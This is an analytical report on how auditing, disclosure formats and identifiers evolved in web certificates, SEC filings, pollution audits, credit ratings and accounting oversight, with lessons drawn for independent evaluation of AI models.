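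A more basic criticism concerns what auditors look for. Unmitigated Risk's *What Does CPA Canada Have to Do With the WebPKI Anyway* contrasts accountants, who check that a company follows its documented procedures, with security specialists, who look for weaknesses. An honest accountant may therefore approve a procedure that is well documented but unsafe. The post also argues that an auditor who presses a client to be more specific risks losing the client's business. Economists have used field experiments to test how being paid by the client affects auditors, but this argument rests on the author's judgement of the industry.

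Defenders of the ETSI scheme reply that it already deals with competence and independence. A national accreditation body examines every audit organisation at least once a year, including the qualifications of its staff. When Mozilla requested more information about individual auditors, the defenders asked what criteria it would apply and whether it had staff who could judge the answers. The question about staff was reasonable, because Mozilla had received Symantec's unfavourable reports and not acted on them.

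Auditors can also say that they never promised what browser makers wanted. One participant in the DigiNotar discussion, a former auditor, pointed out that an audit assesses degrees of risk, while a browser has to either trust an authority or not. This is a fair defence of an auditor that misses a subtle flaw, but a weaker one for DigiNotar's auditor, because a security specialist would probably have noticed the missing antivirus software and the shared password within days.

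In 2009, before any of these failures, the blog Financial Cryptography proposed opening the audits to volunteers, who would check an authority against each published criterion and sign their findings. A professional auditor would then review their statements. A commenter objected that outsiders can read an authority's policies but can't watch it create its keys. The objection would also apply to DigiNotar, because no volunteer could have seen its internal network.

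Audits by both routes continue, Let's Encrypt is audited too, and certificate authorities still pay their auditors. The audits are somewhat more open than they were. For example, *TSP KPN Findings in 2025 ETSI Audit* reports a minor finding about an internal audit at a subcontractor. PKIoverheid, the Dutch government's certificate programme, posted it in Mozilla's public database.

### Did openness or the browser makers repair the system?

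| Early choice, and who made it | Openness at the start | Defect, and how long it lasted | Who removed it, and at what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat root list, by Netscape in 1995 | Specification | Any authority can vouch for any site; 31 years and still present | Nobody, although logs make abuse easier to find |
| No public record of certificates, by Netscape and the first authorities | Specification, but not results | False certificates could stay hidden; about 23 years | Google, then Apple, through browser rules; log operators pay to run the logs, and the names of private sites become public |
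| Paid annual audit, by accountants, ETSI and Microsoft in 2000–2001 | Specification | Serious faults went unnoticed or ignored; over 25 years and still in use | Nobody, although browser makers added checks of their own |
| Certificates sold and installed by hand, by VeriSign and its rivals from 1995 | Specification | Many sites stayed unencrypted; about 20 years | Let's Encrypt, at its sponsors' expense, with pressure from browser makers |

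Public logs helped even though they came late. They exposed Symantec's test certificates, which audits had apparently missed for six years, and they also exposed CrossCert. But logs are of little use if nobody reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for Cloudflare's IP address 1.1.1.1 without permission. The certificates were in the public logs, yet Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025 and admitted that its monitoring had failed. Chrome and Firefox users were safe because those browsers had never trusted Fina, but Windows did trust it.

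The browser makers' power was not enough either. They could have removed DigiNotar in July 2011 if they had known about the break-in, but they learned of it only after a user complained. The system improved when a gatekeeper made the evidence public and then acted on it. The certificate authorities and auditors probably would not have done this by themselves, as the 2019 vote on certificate lifetimes suggests.

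It is harder to say whether openness from the start would have worked. The technique existed by 1995, the year of SSL's release, when a company called Surety began to publish hashes of its customers' records in the *New York Times* so that nobody could alter the records later without detection. Netscape dominated the browser market and could have required something similar while there were only a handful of authorities to persuade. But the strict test of Liebowitz and Margolis also requires that Netscape knew secret certificates would become a serious problem, and in 1995 hardly anyone was attacking them. The case for remediable lock-in is much stronger after 2011, when the danger was well known but general enforcement still took seven years.

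Relying on gatekeepers also has dangers. Google makes the most popular browser, runs several of the logs and has its own certificate authority, so it sets rules for its competitors. A 2024 EU law requires browsers to recognise certain website certificates from government-approved authorities. More than 500 researchers warned that an earlier draft would stop browser makers from removing a bad authority, and lawmakers then added wording to protect the browsers' own security rules. A law that recognised AI auditors could create the same conflict if a regulator approved an auditor that large customers did not trust.

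A public log of AI test results would be weaker than Certificate Transparency for two reasons. First, a certificate is worthless unless a browser sees it, so the browser can require proof that it was logged. A developer can withhold an embarrassing test result without anyone noticing a gap. Second, a site owner knows which certificates it ordered, but nobody has a comparable list of correct scores. An outsider who doubted a logged result would usually have to repeat the test, which requires access to the model.

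## Historical evidence from financial reporting formats and identifiers

Company accounts resemble AI test scores more closely than website certificates do. Companies publish figures about themselves, and outsiders can compare those figures only if every company labels the same thing in the same way. In the United States, listed companies send their accounts to the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Outsiders who use these accounts depend on three early choices about who may distribute the filings, how a computer reads the numbers, and which code identifies each share or bond. All three arose in one industry but differed greatly in openness.

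### The reading room and the private contract

Before electronic filing arrived in the 1980s, the place to get a company's public filings quickly was the SEC's public reference room in Washington. In a discussion hosted by the SEC Historical Society (2006), three former officials recalled that 15 to 20 private companies kept staff there, that the copiers produced a quarter of a million pages a day, and that people tore documents as they fought over them. A filing could reveal that somebody was buying up a company's shares, so traders could profit from hearing about it first. The trader Ivan Boesky had more than one of the private companies in the reference room on retainer and gave a bonus to whichever called him first.

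The SEC's chairman, John Shad, wanted an electronic library instead. This became EDGAR, which started as a pilot with 250 companies in 1985. The full system would cost an estimated $30 million, while the SEC's entire 1983 budget was a little over $90 million. Under an existing barter deal, a contractor gave the SEC free microfiche copies of filings and made its money by selling copies to the public. Shad's staff planned to pay for EDGAR the same way. EDGAR's contractor would also have to build a network to deliver the filings, since there was no public internet.

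Congressman John Dingell objected that the plan bypassed Congress's control of spending and gave a private firm a licence to sell public documents. His hearings delayed the project for years. Congress eventually paid for the parts of EDGAR that received filings and served the SEC's own staff, but distribution stayed in private hands.

The EDGAR contract went to Mead Data Central, owner of the Lexis and Nexis databases, in 1989. Taxpayer Assets Project's *SEC's EDGAR on Net, What Happened and Why* (1993), by a group that campaigned against the contract, gives the original terms. Mead would sell each day's filings in bulk for $30,000 to $175,000 a year. Searching them on Mead's own service cost about $240 to $360 an hour, or roughly $12,500 to $18,700 a year for an investor who searched for an hour a week. The government received only a microfiche copy, and Mead kept the electronic records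 on its computers in Ohio. Library groups asked for online access through the 1,400 libraries in the federal depository programme, which keep government documents for the public. The contractor said this could cost $18 million a year, and the proposal went no further.

### A free copy on the internet

The Internet Multicasting Service, a small non-profit run by Carl Malamud, worked with New York University on a National Science Foundation grant that paid for EDGAR data at Mead's commercial price. According to *The EDGAR Project*, a paper by the university's team, the free service opened in January 1994 and was on the web by March.

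The service was deliberately modest. In a letter to congressional staff, the Internet Multicasting Service (1993) explained that it bought a tape that arrived by courier the next day, which left paying customers with a lead of at least 24 hours. Its connection could serve perhaps 50 people at once. Malamud promised to stop after two years and said the aim was to find out whether the government could do a $70.6 million job for a few hundred thousand dollars. (The larger figure probably covered much more than distribution.)

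Accounts of the SEC's role differ. The Taxpayer Assets Project says that SEC staff opposed almost every proposal for wider access, and that supporters kept the grant quiet so that Mead could not block it. In his letter, Malamud says that he and the SEC's chief information officer, John Lane, thought of the project together, and that Mead had copies of the original documents. Neither account is neutral, because the campaigners wanted credit for defeating the agency and Malamud was answering a complaint from Dingell about secrecy.

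By August 1995 the experiment was nearly over. Love (1995), who led the Taxpayer Assets Project's campaign, notes that the House of Representatives had received a bill to privatise EDGAR on 27 July. Malamud offered to lend the SEC his computers and train its staff, and the running cost would probably be under $200,000 a year. The SEC's new chairman, Arthur Levitt, rejected offers from private companies because each would have limited the information or attached "too many commercial strings", according to the announcement reprinted in *SEC Press Release* (Love, 1995).

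The SEC opened its own free site on 28 September 1995. The agency credited Malamud with a "critical role" (Los Angeles Times, *SEC to Open Investment Information Site on World Wide Web*, 1995). Love and Malamud (1995) report in *SEC Edgar Database May Not Last* that his service had by then distributed over three million documents and that people were retrieving more than 17,000 a day. Information industry lobbyists were still trying to close the new site.

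The SEC kept the 24-hour delay, partly to leave commercial services something to sell, until about 2002, when another chairman called it absurd. In April 2006, people still had to use a private service to search the full text of filings.

The private contract was a reasonable choice in the 1980s, when the government had no other way to reach the public. By 1993 the internet provided one, but the contract remained in place. Malamud, who later campaigned for free access to European standards, ended the impasse by running a cheap alternative that officials could see working. Users could try it without giving up their existing service, and only one agency had to make the final decision.

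### How XBRL labels a number

EDGAR delivered filings as text, which computers could not analyse reliably. Companies may use different names for the same item, such as "net sales" and "revenue", and figures can be in thousands or millions. Compustat, a commercial database, had people type in the figures from paper, and a former official recalls that its data ran three to six months behind.

The SEC's first remedy was the Financial Data Schedule, a form on which companies copied 20 to 25 figures from their accounts. It did not count as part of the official filing, and auditors did not have to approve it. Companies gave it little attention, the data were hardly usable, and the SEC abandoned it.

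XBRL, short for eXtensible Business Reporting Language, attaches a label to each figure. Suppose that Acme, an invented company, had revenue of $4.2 billion in 2025. The tagged figure could look like this:

`<us-gaap:Revenues contextRef="FY2025" unitRef="USD" decimals="-6">4200000000</us-gaap:Revenues>`

- `us-gaap:Revenues` refers to an entry in a public dictionary, the taxonomy, which defines the item under American accounting rules.
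- `contextRef` refers to another part of the file, which gives Acme's SEC number and the period from 1 January to 31 December 2025.
- `unitRef` gives the currency.
- `decimals="-6"` means that the figure is accurate to the nearest million.

A program can use these labels to collect the same item from thousands of companies. The idea came from Charles Hoffman, an accountant in Washington State, who began working on it in 1998 with support from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A consortium of accounting firms, software companies and others published the first specification in 2000. Anyone could read and use it for free, and organisations could join the consortium for a fee. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, later took over the US taxonomy and now invites public comment on changes to it.

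After a voluntary pilot, the SEC made XBRL compulsory in three steps.

| For periods ending after | Companies that had to start |
|---|---|
| 15 June 2009 | About 500 of the largest, with more than $5 billion of shares in public hands |
| 15 June 2010 | Other large companies, with at least $700 million |
| 15 June 2011 | All the rest |

Companies tagged the main statements first and had another year to start tagging the individual figures in the footnotes, which are harder because they vary so much. The SEC published all the tagged files for free, so the results were open from the start of the mandate. XBRL's specification was also open from the start, and its process was fairly open.

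### Custom tags, errors and duplicate files

XBRL lets companies create their own tags because their businesses differ. Acme, for example, might label its income `acme:RobotRentalIncome` because no standard tag mentions robots, and a program that looks for `Revenues` would then miss the figure. SEC Historical Society speakers raised this concern in 2006, three years before the SEC mandated XBRL.

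In 2010 Roger Debreceny and colleagues recalculated the totals in about 400 of the first XBRL filings and found errors in a quarter of them. Some companies had entered a positive number where a negative one belonged. In 2011 they reported that about 40% of the custom tags they examined in early filings were unnecessary, because the taxonomy already contained an equivalent. In 2012 Trevor Harris and Suzanne Morsfield of Columbia University reported that fewer than one in ten of the investors they surveyed used the data.

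The SEC repeated a feature of the failed Financial Data Schedule. Companies had only limited legal liability for their XBRL data during an initial period, and auditors did not have to check it.

The SEC also had companies send the readable report and the XBRL data as separate files, so every tagged number appeared twice and the two versions could disagree without a reader noticing. Inline XBRL solves this by putting the tags inside the readable report. The consortium published the specification in 2010, and the British tax authority required it from 2011, but the SEC phased it in only between 2019 and 2021. Inline XBRL was not ready when the American mandate began, so the original choice was hardly a mistake. The later delay is a better candidate for remediable lock-in, because a working remedy existed for most of a decade and the SEC could have required it earlier.

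Openness helped people find and correct mistakes. In 2015 the consortium's American branch set up a committee that publishes automated checks, which any company can run before it files. Outsiders can also use the tags to check commercial data. Roman Chychyla and Alexander Kogan (2015) compared 30 accounting items from the tagged filings of about 5,000 companies with the figures in Compustat and found significant differences in 17. Some of the differences are deliberate, because Compustat adjusts figures to make companies easier to compare, but researchers who used only the database could not have seen how large the adjustments were.

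Custom tags are still common. The European Union started requiring inline XBRL about a decade after the American mandate, and it also required companies to link most of their custom tags to the closest standard tag with a broader meaning. A program that did not recognise Acme's tag for robot income could follow the link to the standard tag for revenue. The link is a kind of converter that lets companies describe something unusual in a form that software can still process.

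### Which investors benefited

The SEC hoped that XBRL would help small investors catch up with large ones. Because the biggest companies had to adopt it first, researchers could compare them with companies that had not yet adopted it.

Elizabeth Blankespoor, Brian Miller and Hal White (2014) compared changes in bid-ask spreads at companies that adopted XBRL with changes at companies that did not. The spread is the gap between the price at which dealers will buy a share and the price at which they will sell it, and dealers widen it when they fear that the other trader knows more than they do. As an invented example, suppose that spreads used to rise by 2% around annual reports in both groups, and that after the mandate they rose by 5% at the adopters and 3% at the others. The increase grew by three percentage points at the adopters and one at the others, so the researchers would attribute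 only the two-point difference to XBRL.

Blankespoor, Miller and White found that spreads around annual reports widened at the adopters in the first year, relative to other companies. Trading also fell, especially in small trades. This was the opposite of what the SEC had wanted. The results fit the idea that only well-equipped investors could use the new data, so small investors held back. The effect seemed to weaken in later years.

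The first adopters were all very large and first reported in XBRL soon after the financial crisis, so with this design, anything else that affected large companies differently in those years could be mistaken for an effect of XBRL. Another early study, by Joung Kim, Jee-Hae Lim and Won Gyun No (2012), had more favourable results. It covered 428 of the first adopters and found that share prices became less volatile around filings and reflected information more efficiently.

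Nilabhra Bhattacharya, Young Jun Cho and Jae Kim (2018) used trading records to compare large institutional investors with small ones, such as minor investment funds. After the mandate, the small institutions' reactions to annual reports grew stronger relative to those of the large ones, and the small institutions got better at picking shares.

The claim that the open format first helped large investors more than small ones has some support if "small" means private individuals, but small professional funds seem to have gained on their bigger rivals. A fund with one good programmer could collect figures that had once required a team of typists or an expensive subscription. Most individuals had no programmer, and there were few free tools at first. This explanation is plausible, but we can't tell from trading data alone who used the files. If it is right, outsiders will benefit from open AI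 test results only once somebody builds tools they can use.

The format also changed what companies disclosed. Blankespoor (2019) found that companies put more numbers in their footnotes once they had to tag them in detail.

### A code that costs money to use

A committee of American bankers devised the CUSIP code in the 1960s so that firms could stop identifying shares and bonds by name. Apple's ordinary shares have the code 037833100. The first six characters identify the issuer, the next two identify the security, and the last one catches typing errors. The American Bankers Association owns the system. Standard & Poor's ran it until 2022, when the data company FactSet bought the business.

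Anyone can learn how CUSIP codes work, but banks, funds and data vendors pay for licences to store the codes and pass them on. They cannot easily refuse, because a bank cannot settle a trade with a code that the other side does not recognise. Some American regulators also require CUSIPs on their forms, which adds to the demand for a private product.

Firms outside the United States also pay CUSIP licence fees, because the international code for an American security, its ISIN, contains the CUSIP. Apple's ISIN, US0378331005, consists of "US", the CUSIP 037833100 and the check digit 5. In 2009 the European Commission objected that S&P's European fees were unfairly high. It applied ISO's cost-recovery principle, under which S&P should charge nothing to firms that got the numbers from a data vendor and received no service from S&P.

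S&P settled by agreeing to drop the fees for these indirect users in Europe, according to Mondo Visione's *Antitrust* (2011), which reprints the Commission's announcement. Firms that wanted the numbers directly could buy a daily file for $15,000 a year, adjusted for inflation. The European fund industry's association put the saving at about $100 million a year, according to A-Team Insight's *Efama Applauds EU Commission Decision to Protect European ISIN Data Users*.

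The Commission did not rule on whether S&P had broken the law, and S&P's parent company, McGraw-Hill, denied that it had in a draft of the agreement, *Commitments to the European Commission* (2011). The concession was also narrow. Customers had to promise not to extract CUSIPs from the ISINs, although anyone can do this by deleting three characters. The agreement applied only in Europe and expired after five years, around spring 2017.

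Bloomberg Law's *S&P, FactSet, Banking Group Face Antitrust Suit Over CUSIP* (2022) reports that two American financial firms sued the companies behind CUSIP, accusing them of using "bogus and malleable" copyright claims to justify their licences. The judge dismissed every claim except one of illegal monopoly (WatersTechnology, *Antitrust complaint against Cusip can go forward, SDNY judge rules*). On 28 August 2026 she allowed the case to continue on behalf of a much larger group of paying users (Natale, 2026, *Federal court moves to certify class in Cusip antitrust suit*). The case now goes to trial or settlement talks, more than four years after it began.

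### A code that is free to read

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, regulators struggled to work out who was exposed to which of its many subsidiaries, because there was no common code for companies. The G20 governments backed a global code, the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), and the international regulators who designed it knew about the CUSIP problem.

The Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, describes how the system works. A committee of regulators and other authorities from more than 50 countries has overseen it since 2012. A non-profit foundation, set up in 2014, accredits the organisations that issue the 20-character codes. These organisations compete for customers. In the United States, a company pays about $50 to $100 to register and the same each year to renew. Fees must not exceed costs. Anyone may download, copy and republish the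 codes and the attached company details for free.

A company pays for its own LEI, and everyone else can look it up for free. CUSIP also charges the people who use its identifiers, which discourages the use that makes an identifier valuable. Charging for registration has drawbacks too, because small organisations complain about the cost and some companies stop renewing, after which their details can go out of date.

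The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) spread partly because it was open, but also because regulators required it. American derivatives regulators began to require an early version in 2012, and from 2018 EU rules barred investment firms from trading for corporate clients that had no LEI. More than two million organisations now have one.

### The American rule of 2026

The Financial Data Transparency Act, passed in December 2022, required nine US agencies to agree on common standards for the data they collect. The agencies published a draft in August 2024 and the final rule on 25 June 2026. They adopted the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) for companies. For shares and bonds, they had proposed the Financial Instrument Global Identifier (FIGI), a free code that the data company Bloomberg created and then gave to a standards consortium, but they dropped it after a fierce argument.

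Much of the argument was about switching costs. Opponents said that firms would have to rebuild their data systems and would still need CUSIPs for everything else. Supporters answered that a free online service already translates between the codes, and that trading could go on as before. Translation is not always simple, though, because a share has one CUSIP but separate FIGIs for the share itself, for each country where it trades and for each exchange. Some mergers and share splits also change the CUSIP but not the FIGI. Opponents added that users would need a paid subscription to distinguish some securities, because the free data was not enough.

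The agencies cited the "notable divergence" of views and chose no identifier for individual securities, neither FIGI nor CUSIP. The Data Foundation, a think tank, had suggested using FIGI alongside the existing codes, according to its *Fact Sheet Financial Data Transparency Act FDTA Final Rule*. The agencies rejected that too, although they may return to the question later.

The same rule therefore accepted one free identifier and rejected another. This is partly because the law required an open identifier for companies but required openness in other standards only "to the extent practicable". The other likely reason is that FIGI was competing with CUSIP, which had a head start of roughly forty years, while no code for companies was as entrenched. It is hard to say which reason mattered more, but an open alternative with a free converter was not enough to displace CUSIP from official reporting.

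The rule took effect on 1 October 2026 but does not yet change what anyone has to report. Most of the agencies must put their own standards into effect by mid-2028, and they have a lot of freedom. They could accept other company codes or expired LEIs, or ask for an LEI only from companies that already have one.

The rule does not name a file format either. Its requirements, quoted in XBRL US (2026), include data that computers can search and read, with documented definitions. The format must also be free of proprietary restrictions or available under an open licence, as far as practicable. XBRL meets these requirements, and a successor might too. This makes XBRL easier to replace, but two agencies could choose formats that don't work together.

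### Why the most open choice still produced bad data

| Early choice, and who made it | Openness at the start | Defect, and how long it lasted | Who removed it, and at what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private distribution of EDGAR filings, by the SEC in 1989 | Results, but only for a fee or in the reading room | Expensive access for about six years, then a one-day delay for about six more | The SEC, after Malamud's trial; a few hundred thousand dollars for the trial and probably less than $200,000 a year afterwards |
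| XBRL in a separate file with custom tags, by accountants from 1998 and the SEC in 2009 | Specification and results, and much of the process | Duplicate files for about 12 years; needless custom tags for 17 years and still present | The SEC ended the duplicate files, and companies paid to change their software; nobody has ended the custom tags |
| CUSIP with paid licences, by American bankers from the 1960s | Specification, but not free use of the codes | Fees and limits on reuse; decades, and still present | Nobody in the United States; the European Commission removed some fees for five years |

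CUSIP, the least open of the three, has kept its defect longest, as supporters of early openness would expect. But it is also the oldest, and its users depend on one another, as readers of EDGAR never did. The SEC could open a free website without asking any bank to change its software. With only three cases, we can't separate the effect of openness from the effect of needing all users to switch at once.

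XBRL is a harder case for those supporters. Anyone could read its rules and download its results, yet a quarter of the first filings contained errors. The early history of EDGAR suggests that one reason was that the first XBRL files were only partly official. Shad had insisted, against opposition inside and outside the SEC, that the electronic version of a filing be the official one, and a former official believed that nobody would have taken it seriously otherwise. The Financial Data Schedule had no official status. A shared file for AI test results would run the same risk if developers published it beside their announcements and nobody was accountable for its contents.

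## Field experiments and statistical studies of paid auditors

DigiNotar chose and paid the auditors who certified it before its break-in, but one case cannot show whether the payment influenced them. To isolate the effect of payment, researchers compare auditors who depend on their clients with auditors who do the same work on other terms. Good comparisons of this kind exist for factory pollution and bond ratings. Related studies of company accounts and hiring software cover outside inspection of auditors and the publication of their findings.

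### A trial with polluting factories

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to have an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The court foresaw a conflict of interest, so an audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the factories, the auditors and the regulator all considered the results unreliable.

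Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. A random draw put 233 plants under new rules, while the other 240 continued as before. The new rules changed four things:

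1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund, not the plant, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900).
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the rest 52,500.

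Near the end, the colleges also made surprise checks at some of the plants under the old rules and found large errors in the ordinary audits. For airborne particles, auditors placed 73% of these plants just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it), while the colleges found only 19% in that range. The auditors reported 7% of the plants above the limit, while the colleges found 59%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

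The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining the scheme.

Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost an estimated 40,000, so some auditors probably didn't take all the readings they reported.

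The plants under the new rules also polluted 28% less, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* from J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations, since it seldom imposed severe penalties on plants slightly above a limit but often cut off the power of plants that exceeded one tenfold. The size of the reduction is less certain than the effect on false reports, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell by almost half.

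### Which changes made the difference?

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as one package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they argue that some would fail alone. Without random assignment, an auditor could still win business through a reputation for leniency. With higher pay but no repeat checks, an auditor could keep the money, or pass some back to the plant, and still invent the readings.

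Two comparisons suggest that checks and bonuses mattered in addition to the choice of auditor, though neither comparison was randomised. At plants under the new rules, reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began in the second year, but it did not at the other plants. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that someone could check them there too.

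This matters because Gujarat adopted only part of the package. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the organisation that helped fund the trial, reports that the regulator's leaders approved the reform in 2012 but had to wait until 2015 for the court's consent. Software now assigns auditors at random, and the plants pay a fixed fee, but by 2019 the state had not introduced repeat checks at the plants. A former official told 3ie that the regulator had adopted the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. We cannot tell from the trial how well random assignment works without the checks.

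The original arrangement lasted 19 years, although everybody involved disliked it. Two other Indian states considered Gujarat's reform but did not change their own rules. India's national audit rules of 2025 provided for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. The blogger gulzar05 (2015) replied that some Indian states already assigned independent auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings. He considered the old pollution audits an unfairly weak comparison, since nobody should have expected them to work. His criticism of the trial's novelty is fair, but AI developers who choose and pay their own assessors use much the same arrangement as those old audits.

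Gujarat's rules would be easier to apply to AI in some ways and harder in others. The trial drew on about 40 audit firms, which made it easy to separate an auditor from a favoured client. If only three firms can test an advanced model, its developer can stay on good terms with all of them. Auditors also need longer to understand an AI system than to sample wastewater, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where learning about a client is expensive. In a small market, however, a regulator could repeat part of every audit instead of one in five. Developers can also keep an exact copy of the model for the second test, whereas wastewater changes from day to day. But while the colleges only had to sample a chimney and a drain, repeating an AI test requires access to a secret product.

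### When borrowers began to pay for their ratings

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. The two largest American agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), used to charge the investors who read the ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and S&P did the same in July 1974.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the four-year gap as a natural experiment, comparing Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Anything that made bonds safer in general should have raised both agencies' ratings, so it would not explain why S&P caught up.

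S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which saved a typical issuer about 0.1 percentage points of interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974. Ratings rose only for bonds likely to bring S&P higher fees and those whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This makes it less likely that S&P was making a general correction to overly strict ratings, since that should have helped other bonds too. Still, the comparison with Moody's does not show which agency's earlier ratings were more accurate.

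The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the issuer-pays model, arguing that it gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It notes that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. However, this shows only that the agencies ranked the securities roughly correctly. If an agency raised every rating by one category, the ranking would stay the same but all the ratings would be too high.

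Investors can also want inflated ratings. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, studied Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, and found that it tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulators let some investors hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so an investor may prefer a risky bond with a high rating. If Fazeli is right, changing who pays is not enough to prevent inflated ratings when the new payer also profits from them. A company that wants to deploy a cheap AI model could have a similar reason to want the model to pass an audit.

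The conflict could be worse in AI evaluation because there are so few large developers. If an honest report drives away one client, an auditor with fifty equal clients loses 2% of its income, while an auditor with four loses 25%. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia that compared an issuer-paid rating agency with an investor-paid one and found a wider gap between their ratings where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. A reputation for honesty can offset this pressure, and it may be worth more to a large audit firm than to a small one, but the big rating agencies had valuable reputations before 2008 and still issued inflated ratings.

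A poor safety audit of an AI model may also never come to light, because the harm it missed may be rare or hard to trace to the model. By contrast, a company's default shows everyone that its high credit rating was wrong.

### How private ratings became part of the law

Brokers had to hold capital in case their bonds lost value, and in 1975 the SEC began requiring less for bonds with high ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". The SEC did not define the phrase. Its staff accepted Moody's, S&P and a smaller agency, Fitch, and decided on later applicants by letter, without formal criteria. They admitted four more by 1992, but by the end of 2000 mergers had left only the original three.

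S&P had started charging issuers for ratings less than a year before the rule. The SEC didn't require agencies to charge issuers, but it gave special status to agencies that had just started doing so. Other regulators then used the same category in rules for banks, insurers and money market funds, and private investment funds wrote ratings into their own guidelines. An issuer that wanted access to these investors had to buy a rating from one of very few firms.

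It is hard to say how much rating agencies' importance still depends on the quality of their work. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024), in *The Value of Ratings*, explain that ratings could strongly affect demand for bonds even if they contained no information about risk, because rules and mandates refer to them. They therefore studied the period before such rules existed. An AI law that accepted reports only from named auditors would create a similar problem, since a long list of clients would no longer be evidence of good audits.

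All three agencies rated the energy company Enron a safe investment until four days before its bankruptcy in December 2001. Congress reformed the system in 2006, replacing the SEC's informal letters with a registration procedure and published criteria, and about ten agencies eventually qualified. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal regulators to remove their references to ratings.

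In the early 2020s, the three largest agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, still accounted for about 95% of outstanding ratings, only a few percentage points less than before the reforms. Newer agencies did better in some markets, such as bonds backed by commercial mortgages. The overall figure may slightly understate their progress because it includes ratings of old bonds. Congress could change federal regulations much more easily than the habits and private contracts that had developed around them. Most issuers also still pay for their ratings.

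Opening the list early might have helped, since an applicant in 1980 would have faced fewer contracts that named its rivals, but this is an untested guess. The case supports the narrower point that published criteria for new assessors have little effect on market shares once investors have organised around the established assessors. AI evaluation has not reached that stage, but it has fewer qualified assessors than finance had credit analysts, so even fair criteria might leave a list of two or three names.

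### A late repair in financial auditing

American law has required audits of listed companies since the 1930s, and the companies have always paid for them. Until 2002 the accounting profession mostly supervised itself, with firms reviewing each other's work. After the frauds at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, or PCAOB, to inspect the auditors.

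The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff to check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The board publishes the faults it finds in individual audits without naming the clients. It keeps criticism of a firm's wider quality controls private if the firm corrects the problem within a year.

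Congress left the payment arrangement in place. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen argued for requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the proposal. The American reform therefore includes something like Gujarat's repeat checks but not its random assignment or central fund, which is roughly the reverse of what Gujarat kept.

Several studies suggest that inspection helped:

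- Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the reform. These firms had been worse than those that stayed, and their former clients were more likely to receive a warning about their survival from the next auditor.
- Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) used the fact that some foreign governments kept the PCAOB's inspectors out. Among foreign companies listed in the United States, those whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect received more such warnings and showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings.
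- Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news once the new oversight covered their auditors. This suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

Unlike the Gujarat experiment, none of these studies used random assignment. Countries that block inspectors may differ in other ways that affect audits, and Sarbanes-Oxley changed many rules at about the same time. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett dealt with the second problem better than most, because inspections reached different auditors on different dates. The three studies use different measures, so they are unlikely to all be misleading in the same direction.

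Much of the problem remains. In 39% of the audits they examined in 2024, inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion, down from 46% a year earlier. Inspectors deliberately choose many risky audits, so these figures overstate the rate for audits generally, but they are still high after two decades of inspections. Publishing the results may also have had little effect on which auditors companies hire. Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman (2010) found no sign that companies used the inspection reports when choosing an auditor.

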